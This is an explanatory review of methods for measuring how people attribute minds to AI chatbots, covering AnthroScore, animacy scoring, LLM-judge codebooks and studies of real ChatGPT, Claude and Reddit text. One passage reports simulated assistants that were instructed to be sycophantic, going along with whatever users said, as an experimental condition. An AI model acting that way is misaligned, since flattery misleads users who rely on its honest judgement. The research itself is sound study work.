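Cheng and colleagues define AnthroScore as a measure of how far a text may lead its reader to anthropomorphise something, so the score does not have to reflect what the writer believes. Their examples of high-scoring sentences include one that begins "Large language models don't actually think", presumably because writers normally discuss thinking in connection with people, even when they deny that it is happening. A researcher who used the score to find users who see a mind in AI would include the sceptic who wrote that sentence.

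Hou and colleagues tested whether such wording affects readers by giving most of their 815 participants either the humanlike or the plain version of their articles. They compared how people's answers changed on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. For 12 of the outcomes, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings, and for the other it was inconclusive. Articles warning of catastrophe did change some opinions in a single session.

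This counts against the idea that humanlike wording quickly changes what people think about AI policy. It is weaker evidence about AnthroScore, because Hou and colleagues did not score their articles with it, and none of their 13 outcomes was whether people think AI has a mind. Still, the definition of AnthroScore assumes an effect on readers that its validation did not test, because the two annotators judged what sentences implied rather than what they themselves came to believe.

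### Why most chat messages are out of reach

AnthroScore needs a third-person mention of the AI, which messages like "Can you shorten this?" and "Thanks, that really helped" don't have. A program could blank out "you" and compare "Can he shorten this?" with "Can it shorten this?", but both would turn a message to the AI into a remark about someone or something else. The original method therefore can't score most of what people type to a chatbot.

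*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) adapted AnthroScore to text written by an AI, which rarely mentions the AI in the third person. The program replaced "I" with a blank where it could, and otherwise put "The" and a blank in front of the sentence. The paper acknowledges that the score then reflects whether the text reads as if a human wrote it, and that the added blank lowers scores. One reason is that "it" has uses that "he" and "she" do not, as in "it is raining". Anyone who adapted AnthroScore to users' messages in a similar way would have to validate it again from the beginning.

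Even text about an AI is hard to score when the writer uses pronouns. In "I asked my chatbot about it and she said not to worry", the program hides "my chatbot" but leaves "she" in place, which gives the model a strong hint. If the next sentence is "She's usually right", it contains no listed term to hide, so the program skips it unless another tool has linked "she" to the chatbot.

### Letting the model guess any word

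An older method also hides a word and has a language model guess it, but doesn't restrict the guesses to pronouns. *Living Machines* (Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to look for sentences in nineteenth-century English books that describe machines as if they were alive, which the paper calls atypical animacy. One example is "And why should one say that the machine does not live?" With "machine" hidden, the model's top guesses include "man", "person", "child" and "king". The program looks up each guess in WordNet, a database of word meanings, to see whether it refers to a living thing. It then averages the answers, giving more weight to likelier guesses, to get a score between 0 (inanimate) and 1 (animate).

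A text can portray a machine as alive without giving it a mind, so Coll Ardanuy and colleagues labelled "humanness" separately, for machines portrayed as sentient and capable of human emotions. Of 593 sentences, 201 portrayed the machine as animate and 81 as human in this sense. The machines in "Our servants, like mere machines, move on their mercenary track without feeling" count as animate but not as human. The best version of the method scored 0.79 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy for animacy and 0.63 for humanness. Human annotators also agreed less about humanness than about animacy.

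*AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) tested both methods on about 600 sentences from the abstracts of AI papers, and the older one did better on every type of sentence. Where the AI was the subject of the verb, for example, the older method scored 0.75 on the same kind of accuracy measure, and AnthroScore scored 0.32. AnthroScore raised no false alarms when it used its own way of hiding the mention, but it found only 11 to 15 per cent of the sentences in which a verb or an adjective made the AI sound human, and 2 per cent of those in which a possessive phrase did.

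Hiding the whole noun phrase causes some of the misses. In a sentence about "conscious AI systems", it removes "conscious", the one word that attributes a mind. In "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities", it removes "cognitive abilities". Lonke and colleagues kept those words by hiding only "ChatGPT", but no English pronoun fits before "'s cognitive abilities". The older method could still fill that blank with a noun, and its success rate on such phrases rose from 30 to 78 per cent, while AnthroScore reached 12 per cent.

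The comparison put AnthroScore at some disadvantage. Lonke and colleagues turned its continuous scores into yes-or-no answers, counting only scores above 1 as "yes" and anything between -1 and 1 as a miss. In academic prose, where scores average around -3, few sentences could score above 1. The test doesn't show how well AnthroScore would rank the same sentences from least to most humanlike, which is closer to its intended use. The other method also had the sentences before and after as context. A single annotator labelled most of the collection, and where a second person labelled a sample, the two often disagreed about borderline cases.

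### Dependence on the model's reading

Both methods reflect the usage in the model's training text. If people have long written that computers "remember" and "refuse", the model will have learned to associate these verbs with "it" and give such sentences a lower score. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a lower bound on the anthropomorphism in a text.

Coll Ardanuy and colleagues show how much a model's predictions can depend on when its training text was written. They took models trained further on books from different periods and had them fill the blank in "They were told that the ____ stopped working". The model adapted to books from before 1850 predicted "man", "prisoners" and "men", while the one adapted to the 1890s predicted "mercury", "machinery" and "machine". They chose this example because it was striking, but it illustrates a difficulty for anyone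 tracking how people write about chatbots over several years. If researchers keep the same model, they will judge the slang of 2026 by the usage of 2019, but if they update it, the scores may change even though the way people write has not.

### Parsing who does what

A grammatical parser avoids the guessing by identifying the subject of each verb. In "I think the chatbot knows", it assigns the thinking to the writer and the knowing to the chatbot, which a plain word count cannot do. However, the researcher again has to list the verbs that imply a mind.

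Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used a more elaborate parser that also labels the role each participant plays in a situation. They searched about 49,000 sentences from online news in the six months before and after the release of ChatGPT for those that put AI in roles such as "Cognizer" (the one who thinks or knows) or "Speaker". The number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011 after the release, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent.

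Because this method returns individual sentences with labelled roles, the team could read them to see why the share fell. More than a fifth of the earlier sentences came from one kind of story about image generators, such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50, 60, and 70," and these stories later became less common. An average AnthroScore for the same articles would not have shown this.

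Ryazanov and colleagues say they measured language, not whether journalists attribute human traits to AI. Their search also left out pronouns and human names. When two of the team judged how strongly the sentences anthropomorphised AI, they agreed on only 65 per cent of the earlier sentences and about 60 per cent of the later ones. The computer scientist tended to see established technical terms where the social scientist saw human qualities. So a program that matched one of them perfectly would still often disagree with the other.

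### Scoring the tone of a whole text

*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) presents a score, HumT, that works even when the text doesn't mention the AI. It depends on whether the text sounds like something a particular person would say. The program puts "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the text and uses GPT-2, a predecessor of today's chatbot models, to calculate how probable each combination is. "Hello!" scores above zero because people say it, while computer code scores below zero. Four annotators judged samples of AI output and web text, and the texts they considered humanlike had significantly higher scores on average.

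HumT can score users' messages, including those that say "you" or name nobody, but it would measure how personal the user sounds rather than how human the user makes the AI sound. Text with "I", other pronouns and warm language tends to score higher, so "I'm so nervous about tomorrow" would probably score high whether the user typed it to a chatbot, a sister or a diary. HumT is more useful for scoring the chatbot's replies, which could help researchers test whether people write differently to a chatbot that sounds more like a person.

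## Can single chat messages be labelled for mind attribution?

AnthroScore works only on text that mentions the AI, and a word count doesn't show whose mind a word describes. Human readers have neither problem. They can see that a user who writes "You get my jokes better than my brother does" is crediting the chatbot with understanding. But people would need months to read a few hundred thousand messages, so researchers now write down their rules and have a large language model, called an LLM judge, apply them. Yan and colleagues built one for mind attribution, though they tested it only on conversations in which language models played the users.

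### Who attributes a mind to whom

Yan and colleagues distinguish four directions of attribution. A user's message can attribute a mental state to the user ("I'm dreading Monday") or to the assistant ("You'd hate my boss"). An assistant's message can attribute one to the assistant ("I love this idea") or to the user ("You sound worn out"). A single message can attribute mental states to both the user and the assistant, as in "I'm glad you understand."

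Only the user-to-assistant direction shows how users treat the AI. The user-to-self direction is not very useful as a measure, because the judge found it in 96 per cent of labelled user messages. Yan and colleagues also tested whether the rate of words from the Mind Perception Dictionary could identify messages in which users attributed a mind to the assistant. Among messages of similar length, the word rate scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Users who came for personal guidance used more mental-state words than users with everyday requests, but they did not attribute a mind to the assistant more often.

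### The rules for users' messages

Under the codebook (the written labelling rules), a user's message counts as mind attribution if its wording represents the assistant as having a mental state or capacity, such as wanting, remembering or judging. The label therefore captures only the attribution that users express. The messages below are invented to illustrate the rules.

| User's message | Counts? | Reason |
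|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that fixed it." | No | The gratitude is the user's own |
| "Do you know when the museum opens?" | No | Asks only for information |
| "Do you know what I'm like when I'm tired?" | Yes | Treats the assistant as knowing a person |
| "How are you?" | No | A routine greeting |
| "Do you ever get bored?" | Yes | Asks about the assistant's feelings |
| "You're a brilliant editor." | No | Praises what the assistant did |
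| "You really get my sense of humour." | Yes | The praise names understanding |
| "The blue one's better, isn't it?" | Yes | Asks for the assistant's judgement |
| "I had a row with my sister." | No | Personal, but not framed for a listener |
| "You're the first one I've told about the row." | Yes | Presents the assistant as a confidant |

Most of these decisions seem reasonable, but some of the rules could produce misleading scores. One rule counts negated statements, such as the codebook's example "I feel no sadness". Applied literally to users, it would also count "I know you don't feel sad", so a sceptic who keeps reminding the chatbot that it has no feelings could get a high score.

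Politeness can also affect the label. Neither a plain "thank you" nor a plain "do you know a good forum?" counts as mind attribution. But in one worked example in the judge's instructions, a user thanks the assistant and then asks whether it knows any good forums, and this counts because the question has a social framing. A polite user can therefore score higher than a curt one for the same request, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

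The codebook also counts over-explaining, when a user adds background so that the assistant will understand. This may be a good sign of mind attribution in someone new to chatbots, but experienced users often add background simply because it gets better answers.

### From two coders to 216,751 messages

Two trained coders labelled eight simulated conversations. The team used the first five to write the codebook and adjust the judge's instructions. The coders labelled the other three after the user-to-assistant rules were final. The agreement figure of 0.90 is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on 30 messages from those three conversations. Alpha compares how often raters disagree with how often they would by chance.

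With only six or seven positives, one disagreement gives an alpha of 0.90, and a second would have lowered it to about 0.8. Two people who had practised with the rules applied them consistently to a few conversations, but a sample this small cannot contain many of the awkward cases.

The judge was GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, which received each message with the one before it. When Yan and colleagues added it as a third rater, alpha for the user-to-assistant direction fell to 0.80. The judge matched the coders' agreed labels 95 per cent of the time across all four directions, but that average includes the user-to-self direction, where the correct label is nearly always "yes".

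Yan and colleagues also read the messages on which the judge and a coder disagreed. In one, the user said they had never talked about something with anyone. The judge counted the message, correctly applying the codebook's rule on confiding, but neither coder did. Since two trained people missed the attribution, the rule may not match what readers see in such a message.

The judge was too slow and expensive to label every message. Labelling 15,355 messages cost about $60, and Yan and colleagues estimate that labelling the 216,751 in their main analysis would have cost about $840. They instead trained an encoder on the judge's labels. The encoder is a smaller model that reads a message and gives a yes or no for each direction. At its measured speed, it could label all 216,751 messages in about 25 minutes on one graphics processor.

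On messages held back from training, the encoder agreed with the judge at a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.82 to 0.84 for the user-to-assistant direction. This only measures how well the encoder copies the judge, including the judge's mistakes. The encoder has been compared with people only on the same 30 messages, where it found four of the six that both coders had marked. With so few cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 90 per cent.

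The encoder also agreed less with the judge on longer messages, with a kappa of 0.95 for messages of up to 50 words and between 0.75 and 0.78 for longer ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that it misses short requests inside longer messages because it averages over the whole text. It might therefore miss "what do you think?" at the end of a pasted cover letter, even though it would detect the same question sent alone.

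### Judges on real people's writing

LLM judges have done well on simpler material. Hou and colleagues used one to find humanlike wording in participants' descriptions of a pictured conversation with a chatbot. When they checked 100 descriptions by hand, 94 per cent of the instances the judge had marked were correct (precision), and it had marked 92 per cent of the instances the researchers found (recall). But every participant described one of two pictures, so the descriptions varied far less than ordinary chats do.

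Real chats are harder to label. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. One label was for users implying that the chatbot is sentient, and another was for treating it as a person or as having moral status. Three human raters checked 20 messages for each label. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.34 for sentience and 0.46 for personhood. The model had applied the sentience label to 12 of the 20 messages in that sample, and at least two of the three raters agreed with it on seven of them. It had applied the personhood label to 13 messages, and at least two raters agreed on 10.

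These samples are as small as Yan and colleagues', and half of each came from messages the model had already flagged. The logs also contained a lot of role play and mystical talk, which would be hard to label consistently with any codebook. Still, the low figures are a reason not to assume that an alpha of 0.90 on tidy simulated chats would hold for real ones.

The two codebooks also differ on what counts as mind attribution. Moore and colleagues exclude "Do you understand what I am saying?" because they take "understand" there as a figure of speech or a technical term. Yan and colleagues include "Do you understand what I mean?" Their rates would therefore not be comparable even if both judges made no errors.

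Yan and colleagues also relied on a single judge model, so any quirk of that model could affect all their labels. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reduced this risk by using judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and counting a behaviour as present only if at least two of them found it. It labelled only the assistants' messages, but the same method would work for users' messages. Voting would not help with mistakes that all three models share.

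### What the simulated users did

Yan and colleagues applied their measure to 23,400 conversations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. They told each simulated user to act as an ordinary person and usually added a short description of one of 13 characteristics. They instructed the assistants to be neutral, to encourage the user's independence, or to be sycophantic by putting the user's comfort first and going along with whatever the user said.

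The analysis covered the 21,840 conversations not used to build the measure. On average, users attributed a mind to the assistant in about 34 per cent of their messages. Attachment anxiety, a fear of abandonment combined with a strong wish for closeness, raised that share by 13.4 percentage points compared with a user who had no added description. Extraversion raised it by 12.1 points and an unmet need for social connection by 10.2. A sycophantic assistant raised it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

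The result for unmet social need fits the theory that people see minds in things partly because they want company. But it is weak evidence, since a language model told that it misses "being listened to and understood" may simply write a lonely character the way a novelist would. OSim-8B, one of the models playing the user, also attributed a mind more often when it was described as having several people to talk to and feeling understood. That effect almost disappeared when Yan and colleagues left out messages that repeated words from the description.

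Similarly, simulated users attributed a mind more often when described as having either little experience of AI (4.9 points) or a lot (3.6 points). Perhaps any mention of AI in the description made the model focus more on the assistant. Adding neutral facts, such as hair colour, made almost no difference, so the length of the description was not the cause.

The choice of model mattered more than any of the characteristics. The share of user messages that attributed a mind ranged from 17.8 per cent with GPT-6-luna to 52.9 per cent with OSim-8B, which its developers trained to imitate human behaviour. The four models ranked in the same order by median message length, from 56 words to 183. Both figures were about three times as high for OSim-8B as for GPT-6-luna, so longer messages may account for much of the gap.

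Message length also explains part of the extraversion result. The researchers had described the extravert as "outgoing and talkative", and when they compared messages of similar length, less than half of the effect remained. In the same comparison, 87 per cent of the attachment anxiety effect remained. That effect varied between models, from 24.0 points with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the user to 1.6 with GPT-6.1 Sol. No characteristic had a significant effect with all four models.

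The sycophancy result may not carry over to people either. The instructions made the assistants attribute a mind to themselves 15.2 points more often, but the simulated users barely responded. Yan and colleagues cite a comparison of simulated and real users, *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), as evidence that an AI's attributes matter much more to real users.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial with 981 people that points the other way. The researchers gave some participants a voice assistant with an engaging personality and others one that was more distant and professional. The engaging assistant showed more emotional cues, but its users did not clearly show more in return. Those cues covered much more than mind attribution, and an engaging voice is not the same as a sycophantic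 one, so it is unclear whether people would respond as little as the simulated users did.

### Should "What do you think?" count?

Many of the positive labels depend on questions that ask for the assistant's view. Yan and colleagues searched for phrases such as "what do you think" and "your thoughts" in 3,153 messages that the judge had labelled positive. At least 39.5 per cent contained such a request, and 24.0 per cent contained a request but no other sign of mind attribution. The true figures are probably higher, because hand checks showed that the search missed about two in five of these requests.

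A request for the AI's opinion arguably counts as mind attribution, because the user could have asked only for facts, such as what usually goes wrong with a used car.

But "do you think" is also a common way to soften a question in English. Few people who write "Do you think you could make this shorter?" want to know what the assistant believes, yet a literal reading of the codebook would count it as mind attribution. The task also matters, because people who want feedback on an essay will ask for the assistant's view more often than people who want a recipe, whatever they believe about AI.

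Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting only messages without a view-seeking phrase. The share of all user messages that counted fell from 38.3 to 20.5 per cent. The table shows how the six largest effects changed. Figures marked "about" in the last column are calculated from the proportion of the effect that remained, because the researchers gave only that proportion.

| Characteristic of the simulated user | Change, all attributions (points) | Change, without view-seeking messages (points) |
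|---|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | +13.4 | +6.5 |
| Extraversion | +12.1 | +6.0 |
| Unmet social need | +10.2 | about +8.6 |
| Openness | +8.5 | +3.0 |
| Need to understand and predict | +7.6 | about +6.2 |
| Neuroticism | +5.2 | about +1.3 |

The two largest effects shrank by about half but remained statistically significant, so requests for a view do not fully explain them. Unmet social need now had the largest effect, and the effect of the need to understand and predict shrank relatively little. These are the two motives in Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory. The effects of the personality traits, which the theory does not cover, shrank much more. This modestly supports the stricter count.

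But the stricter count removes too much. It discards messages such as "You know me by now, so what do you think?", which would count as mind attribution even without the question. In a smaller sample, Yan and colleagues dropped only the messages in which such a question was the sole sign of attribution. Attachment anxiety then kept about 85 per cent of its effect, and extraversion about 80 per cent.

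A similar problem arose when the assistant had facts about the user from supposed earlier sessions. Some simulated users asked how it knew these facts, and the codebook counts this as mind attribution because the user is treating the assistant as something that can know things. But a real person who writes "How do you know where I work?" may be thinking of a data leak. Excluding these questions reduced the effect of memory from 3.2 points to 1.8.

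It seems best to label requests for the AI's opinion separately and leave them out of the main score until researchers have shown that they reflect more than the task and the user's politeness. "What do you think about getting old?" is probably better evidence that the user sees a mind in the AI than "What do you think of this paragraph?", because the user isn't asking for feedback on a piece of work. The current codebook doesn't distinguish between the two.

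### What a test on real users would need

Such a test would first need people to label many more messages. To estimate a recall of around 80 per cent to within five points, researchers need about 250 messages that truly attribute a mind. At the simulated rate of 34 per cent, coders would have to read roughly 750 messages to find these. If real users attributed a mind in only 5 per cent of messages, coders would have to read about 5,000. They could save time by reading more of the messages the judge had flagged, but they would also have to read a random sample of the rest to check for cases it had missed.

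The coders should include people who did not help write the rules. The coders should check and report accuracy separately for short and long messages and for different kinds of task, because an error that is harmless on average can still distort a comparison between groups.

Privacy makes it difficult to check labels on real chats. Phang and colleagues ran a classifier called "Attributing Human Qualities" on real ChatGPT conversations and linked the results to survey answers from about 400 users. It flagged conversations more often for users who considered ChatGPT a friend. This is a good model for a larger study, but to protect users' privacy the researchers let no human read the conversations, so nobody could check the labels against the text. They had tested each of their classifiers only on a small set of internal examples. A study of accuracy would need users who agree to let coders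 read at least some of their messages.

Researchers also can't assign personalities to people the way Yan and colleagues assigned them to language models. They would have to measure attachment anxiety or loneliness with a questionnaire, and anxious people may also bring different problems to a chatbot. Giving everyone the same few tasks would reduce that difference. The assistant's style and memory are easier to study because researchers can assign them at random.

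Finally, the researchers would need to ask the same users what they believe about the AI's mind, preferably after the chats so that the questions could not influence the wording. They could then test each rule separately. If people who write "what do you think?" are no more likely than others to say that the chatbot has opinions, the phrase should not count as evidence that the writer holds that belief, even if a judge can label it consistently.

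## What do these measures show in real conversations?

Three studies from 2026 measured how real people write to or about AI. They counted simpler things than Yan and colleagues did with simulated users, and their figures look very different. One found signs of anthropomorphism in more than a fifth of messages to ChatGPT. Another found politeness in only 6 per cent of conversations with Claude. The third found that women in forums about AI companions anthropomorphised more than men did.

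### Three hundred ChatGPT histories

Karnam and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who requested their data from OpenAI and uploaded their conversations to the researchers' website. They made these requests under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The donated histories contain about 138,000 conversations with 825,000 turns, where a turn is one message and ChatGPT's reply. The oldest conversations date from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release.

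Karnam and colleagues recruited the donors through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and their histories covered almost two years on average. Sixty-one per cent were men and 63 per cent were under 35. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. People who tried ChatGPT in 2023, disliked it and stopped are unlikely to have qualified, so the study describes committed users.

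The lead author read 50 conversations and chose four cues as markers: "you" or "your" referring to ChatGPT; politeness, such as "please"; slang or fillers, such as "lol" and "ugh"; and casual engagement, meaning greetings or any message that was not an instruction. The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check every message the donors had written for these cues.

It found at least one such feature in 22.5 per cent of the messages. Of those, 71.7 per cent contained "you", 17.5 per cent politeness, 13.4 per cent casual engagement and 7.5 per cent slang or fillers.

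Users can produce any of these cues without saying that ChatGPT knows, wants or feels anything. Even "Can you shorten this?" counts as a cue, and slang may show only that the user types to everyone the same way. The 22.5 per cent is therefore a rate of conversational wording, not the share of messages in which people saw a mind in ChatGPT.

The rate was also similar across topics, from maths to mental health. One would expect this of a word that English requires in most questions, but it would be odd for a good measure of mind attribution. By contrast, *Anthropomorphism, Sentiment, and AI Hype on Reddit*, a 2026 master's thesis on how people write about chatbots, found that anthropomorphism varied significantly between coding, writing and media use. The cues are still somewhat related to how people use ChatGPT, since donors produced more of them when using it as a companion.

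### What is left without "you"

The four percentages add up to 110 because some messages contain more than one cue. This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many messages would still count if "you" were not treated as a cue.

GPT-4o flagged 225 of every 1,000 messages. About 161 of these contained "you", 39 contained politeness, 30 casual engagement and 17 slang or fillers. If "you" were not counted as a cue, the other 64 flagged messages would still count, because each must have contained another cue. At most 86 messages would count (39 + 30 + 17), if none combined two of the remaining cues. The rate would therefore fall from 22.5 per cent to between 6.4 and 8.6 per cent.

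Even that range includes messages such as "ok, I'm back", which is casual but gives little evidence that the user sees a mind in ChatGPT. Politeness alone appeared in about 3.9 per cent of messages.

### Correcting for labelling mistakes

The flagged share also depends on how often GPT-4o was wrong. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 50 conversations (262 turns), and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's labels for users' messages matched the final human labels 82 per cent of the time.

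If 22.5 per cent of messages contained a cue, a program that always answered "no" would be right 77.5 per cent of the time, not far below GPT-4o's 82 per cent. The 82 per cent also can't be compared directly with the 85.2 per cent agreement between the two human labellers, which Karnam and colleagues use to suggest that people found the labelling almost as hard as GPT-4o did. The 85.2 per cent is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, while the 82 per cent is uncorrected. Unless nearly all messages or almost none had a cue, a kappa that high means that the two people gave the same answer well over 90 per cent of the time.

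A labeller can make two kinds of mistake, and they push the flagged share in opposite directions. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of true cases found, and specificity is the share of other messages that the labeller correctly leaves alone. The flagged share, q, consists of the true cases it finds plus its false alarms:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 - p) × (1 - specificity)

Here p is the true share. Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

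p = (q + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models used as judges. It shows that the uncorrected share tends to be too high when the thing being counted is rare, because many messages could be counted by mistake and few true cases could be missed.

Karnam and colleagues report only overall accuracy, without separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. If both were 82 per cent, which is an assumption, the calculation is:

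p = (0.225 + 0.82 - 1) / (0.82 + 0.82 - 1) = 0.045 / 0.64 = 0.07

Under this assumption, the true share would be about 7 per cent. Out of 1,000 messages, 70 would contain a cue. GPT-4o would correctly flag 58 of those and wrongly flag 167 of the other 930, which adds up to the 225 it flagged. About three in four flagged messages would be false alarms. The 7 per cent is similar to the range left after dropping "you", but only by coincidence, because dropping "you" changes what counts as a cue, while this calculation estimates how many cues of the original kind there were.

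Under other assumptions about GPT-4o's mistakes, the true share could be anywhere from 4.5 to 40.5 per cent with the same accuracy of 82 per cent. It would be 4.5 per cent if all the mistakes were false alarms, because 18 of the 22.5 percentage points would then be wrong, and 40.5 per cent if they were all misses. Since the four cues are mostly visible words, GPT-4o may well have made fewer false alarms than the 7 per cent estimate implies.

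The small sample adds more doubt. With 262 messages, an accuracy of 82 per cent has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, even before allowing for similarities between messages from the same conversation. If sensitivity and specificity are still assumed to be equal, that margin alone means the corrected share could be anywhere from about zero to about 12 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can enlarge errors like this. The closer the labeller is to guessing, the smaller the formula's denominator, and the more a slight mistake in the assumed rates changes the result.

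The 7 per cent is therefore best read as showing how much the rate could change. Karnam and colleagues could replace it with an estimate just by publishing how many of GPT-4o's mistakes in the checked sample were false alarms and how many were misses.

### When mistakes differ between groups

The correction also assumes that the labeller makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) describe a labeller that did not. They had Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, label toxic comments among 1.25 million news-site comments that human raters had already judged. Of the comments the raters considered harmless, Haiku wrongly flagged 12 per cent of those without "you", but 51 per cent of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6 and 10 per cent, respectively.

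Replies deep in a thread contain "you" more often than opening comments do, so toxicity in Haiku's labels rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while in the human labels it fell by 0.12 points. The standard correction increased the false rise to 2.02 points per level because it enlarges false differences along with true ones.

Haiku did not over-flag "you" in dialogues between people and chatbots, and toxicity is not mind attribution, so this bias may not affect studies of ChatGPT users. A similar bias could, though. Suppose a judge tends to mislabel warm language as mind attribution, and women in a sample write more warmly than men. The judge's scores would then be higher for women even if they see no more of a mind in AI than men do. Checking the judge's accuracy separately for each group or period would reveal this.

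### Why the rate stayed flat

Over nearly three years, the donors consistently used conversational cues in 20 to 30 per cent of turns. Over part of that period, people's metaphors for AI in US surveys became more humanlike. The share of ChatGPT's replies that sounded humanlike, for example by using "I" or claiming to be glad, rose from about 30 per cent in mid-2024 to around 60 per cent by the end of the period. If the labels are right, users did not simply copy the chatbot's style.

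Karnam and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether a user was treating ChatGPT as an advisor, an assistant or a companion in each turn. The share of donors who used it as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40 per cent in May 2024 to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2025. A researcher who looked only at "you", politeness, slang and casual remarks would have missed this change.

The growth was much smaller when measured in turns. For the average donor, companion turns increased from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent of all turns. Even if every companion turn contained a cue and no other turn did, this would have raised the cue rate by only 3.4 percentage points, which would be hard to see when the rate already moved between 20 and 30 per cent.

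Labelling mistakes could have flattened the line further. With sensitivity and specificity both at 82 per cent, a doubling of the true rate from 5 to 10 per cent would raise the measured rate only from about 21 to 24 per cent. The flat line is therefore weak evidence that users' behaviour stayed the same.

The companion label also has limitations. GPT-4o assigned it after reading the whole conversation, including ChatGPT's replies. As those replies became more humanlike, they may have made the relationship look closer even when the user's writing hadn't changed. The label also matched the human labels only 72 per cent of the time.

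Role play made up 43 per cent of the companion conversations, and a user who writes "you draw your sword" is addressing a character. But another 24 per cent were about mental health, where users were presumably writing as themselves. The companion label also applied to 35 per cent of turns that used audio, compared with 14 per cent of other turns. Some of the growth may therefore have come from people starting to talk to ChatGPT aloud, which OpenAI made easier with a new model in May 2024.

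### Politeness in 250,000 conversations with Claude

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied a much larger group of users but could see much less of what those users wrote. Their data came from 249,834 conversations that Anthropic sampled at random from its Claude.ai website over two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the researchers' questions through Clio, a tool that labels conversations automatically and releases only totals and summaries.

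One question concerned how politely the user addressed Claude. Clio gave each conversation one of five labels:

| Label | What it covers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Terse commands with no softening or acknowledgement | 81.5% |
| Neutral | A matter-of-fact tone without the usual polite words | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Dismissive, hostile or demeaning language | 0.9% |
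| Deferential | Excessive politeness or apology | 0.4% |

Bluntness and neutrality can be hard to tell apart. "Summarise this article", for example, might get either label. So the combined figure of 93 per cent is probably more dependable than the 81.5 per cent.

The researchers had tested each label on ten conversations from a public collection. At first the model agreed with them 56 per cent of the time, and they rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten. Perfect agreement on the examples used to write the instructions is weak evidence that the model would label new conversations correctly, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking any labels against the Claude conversations themselves.

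The results suggest that most people skip courtesies when they want something from a chatbot. Habit could explain why some people use them. But a curt user may still see a mind in Claude.

### What forum members write about their companions

People who post in forums about AI companions are more likely to discuss what the AI is like. *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities* (Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) used public data from three such communities on Reddit. Adults anthropomorphised chatbots more than teenagers did, and women more than men. Anthropomorphism was associated with positive emotion, particularly joy, and was less common in emotionally neutral writing. Both links were stronger among adults.

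The age result does not show that adults in general anthropomorphise AI more, because the two groups might visit the companion forum for different reasons. Adults may join because they have an AI partner, while some teenagers may come for the jokes or to report faults in an app. That could explain the result even if young people are especially likely to see a mind in a chatbot.

The subject of a post could also explain part of the link with emotion. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used several language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Only 45 per cent were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, although the search terms favoured posts about relationships and attachment. Of the posts about bots in general, 85 per cent contained no emotional language from the user, compared with 33 per cent of posts about the user's own bot.

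Differences in topic can make joy and anthropomorphism correlate across a forum's posts, even if joy has no effect on how any individual sees their companion. A post about a price increase is likely to be neutral and to treat the AI as a product, while "He remembered my birthday!" is joyful, calls the AI "he" and says it remembers. Comparing only posts about people's own companions would be a better test of whether joy has an effect.

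Members of these forums do not necessarily think that their companions are human, either. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, classed only 1.3 per cent as treating their companions as fully human and only 1.9 per cent as keeping a clear boundary between AI and human. Most fitted neither description, which is a problem for any measure that sorts people into believers and sceptics.

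### Why the three results cannot be ranked

The two studies counted different things in different units, and the forum study compared groups of people, so we cannot conclude from their figures (22.5 per cent for ChatGPT and 6 per cent for Claude) that ChatGPT users anthropomorphise more than Claude users.

| Study | What people wrote | What the measure covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | Messages to ChatGPT | "You", politeness, slang or casual remarks in each message | 22.5% of messages |
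| Shao and colleagues | Conversations with Claude | Politeness over a whole conversation | 6.0% polite or deferential |
| Mubashir and colleagues | Reddit posts in companion forums | Anthropomorphism of chatbots | Higher among adults and women |

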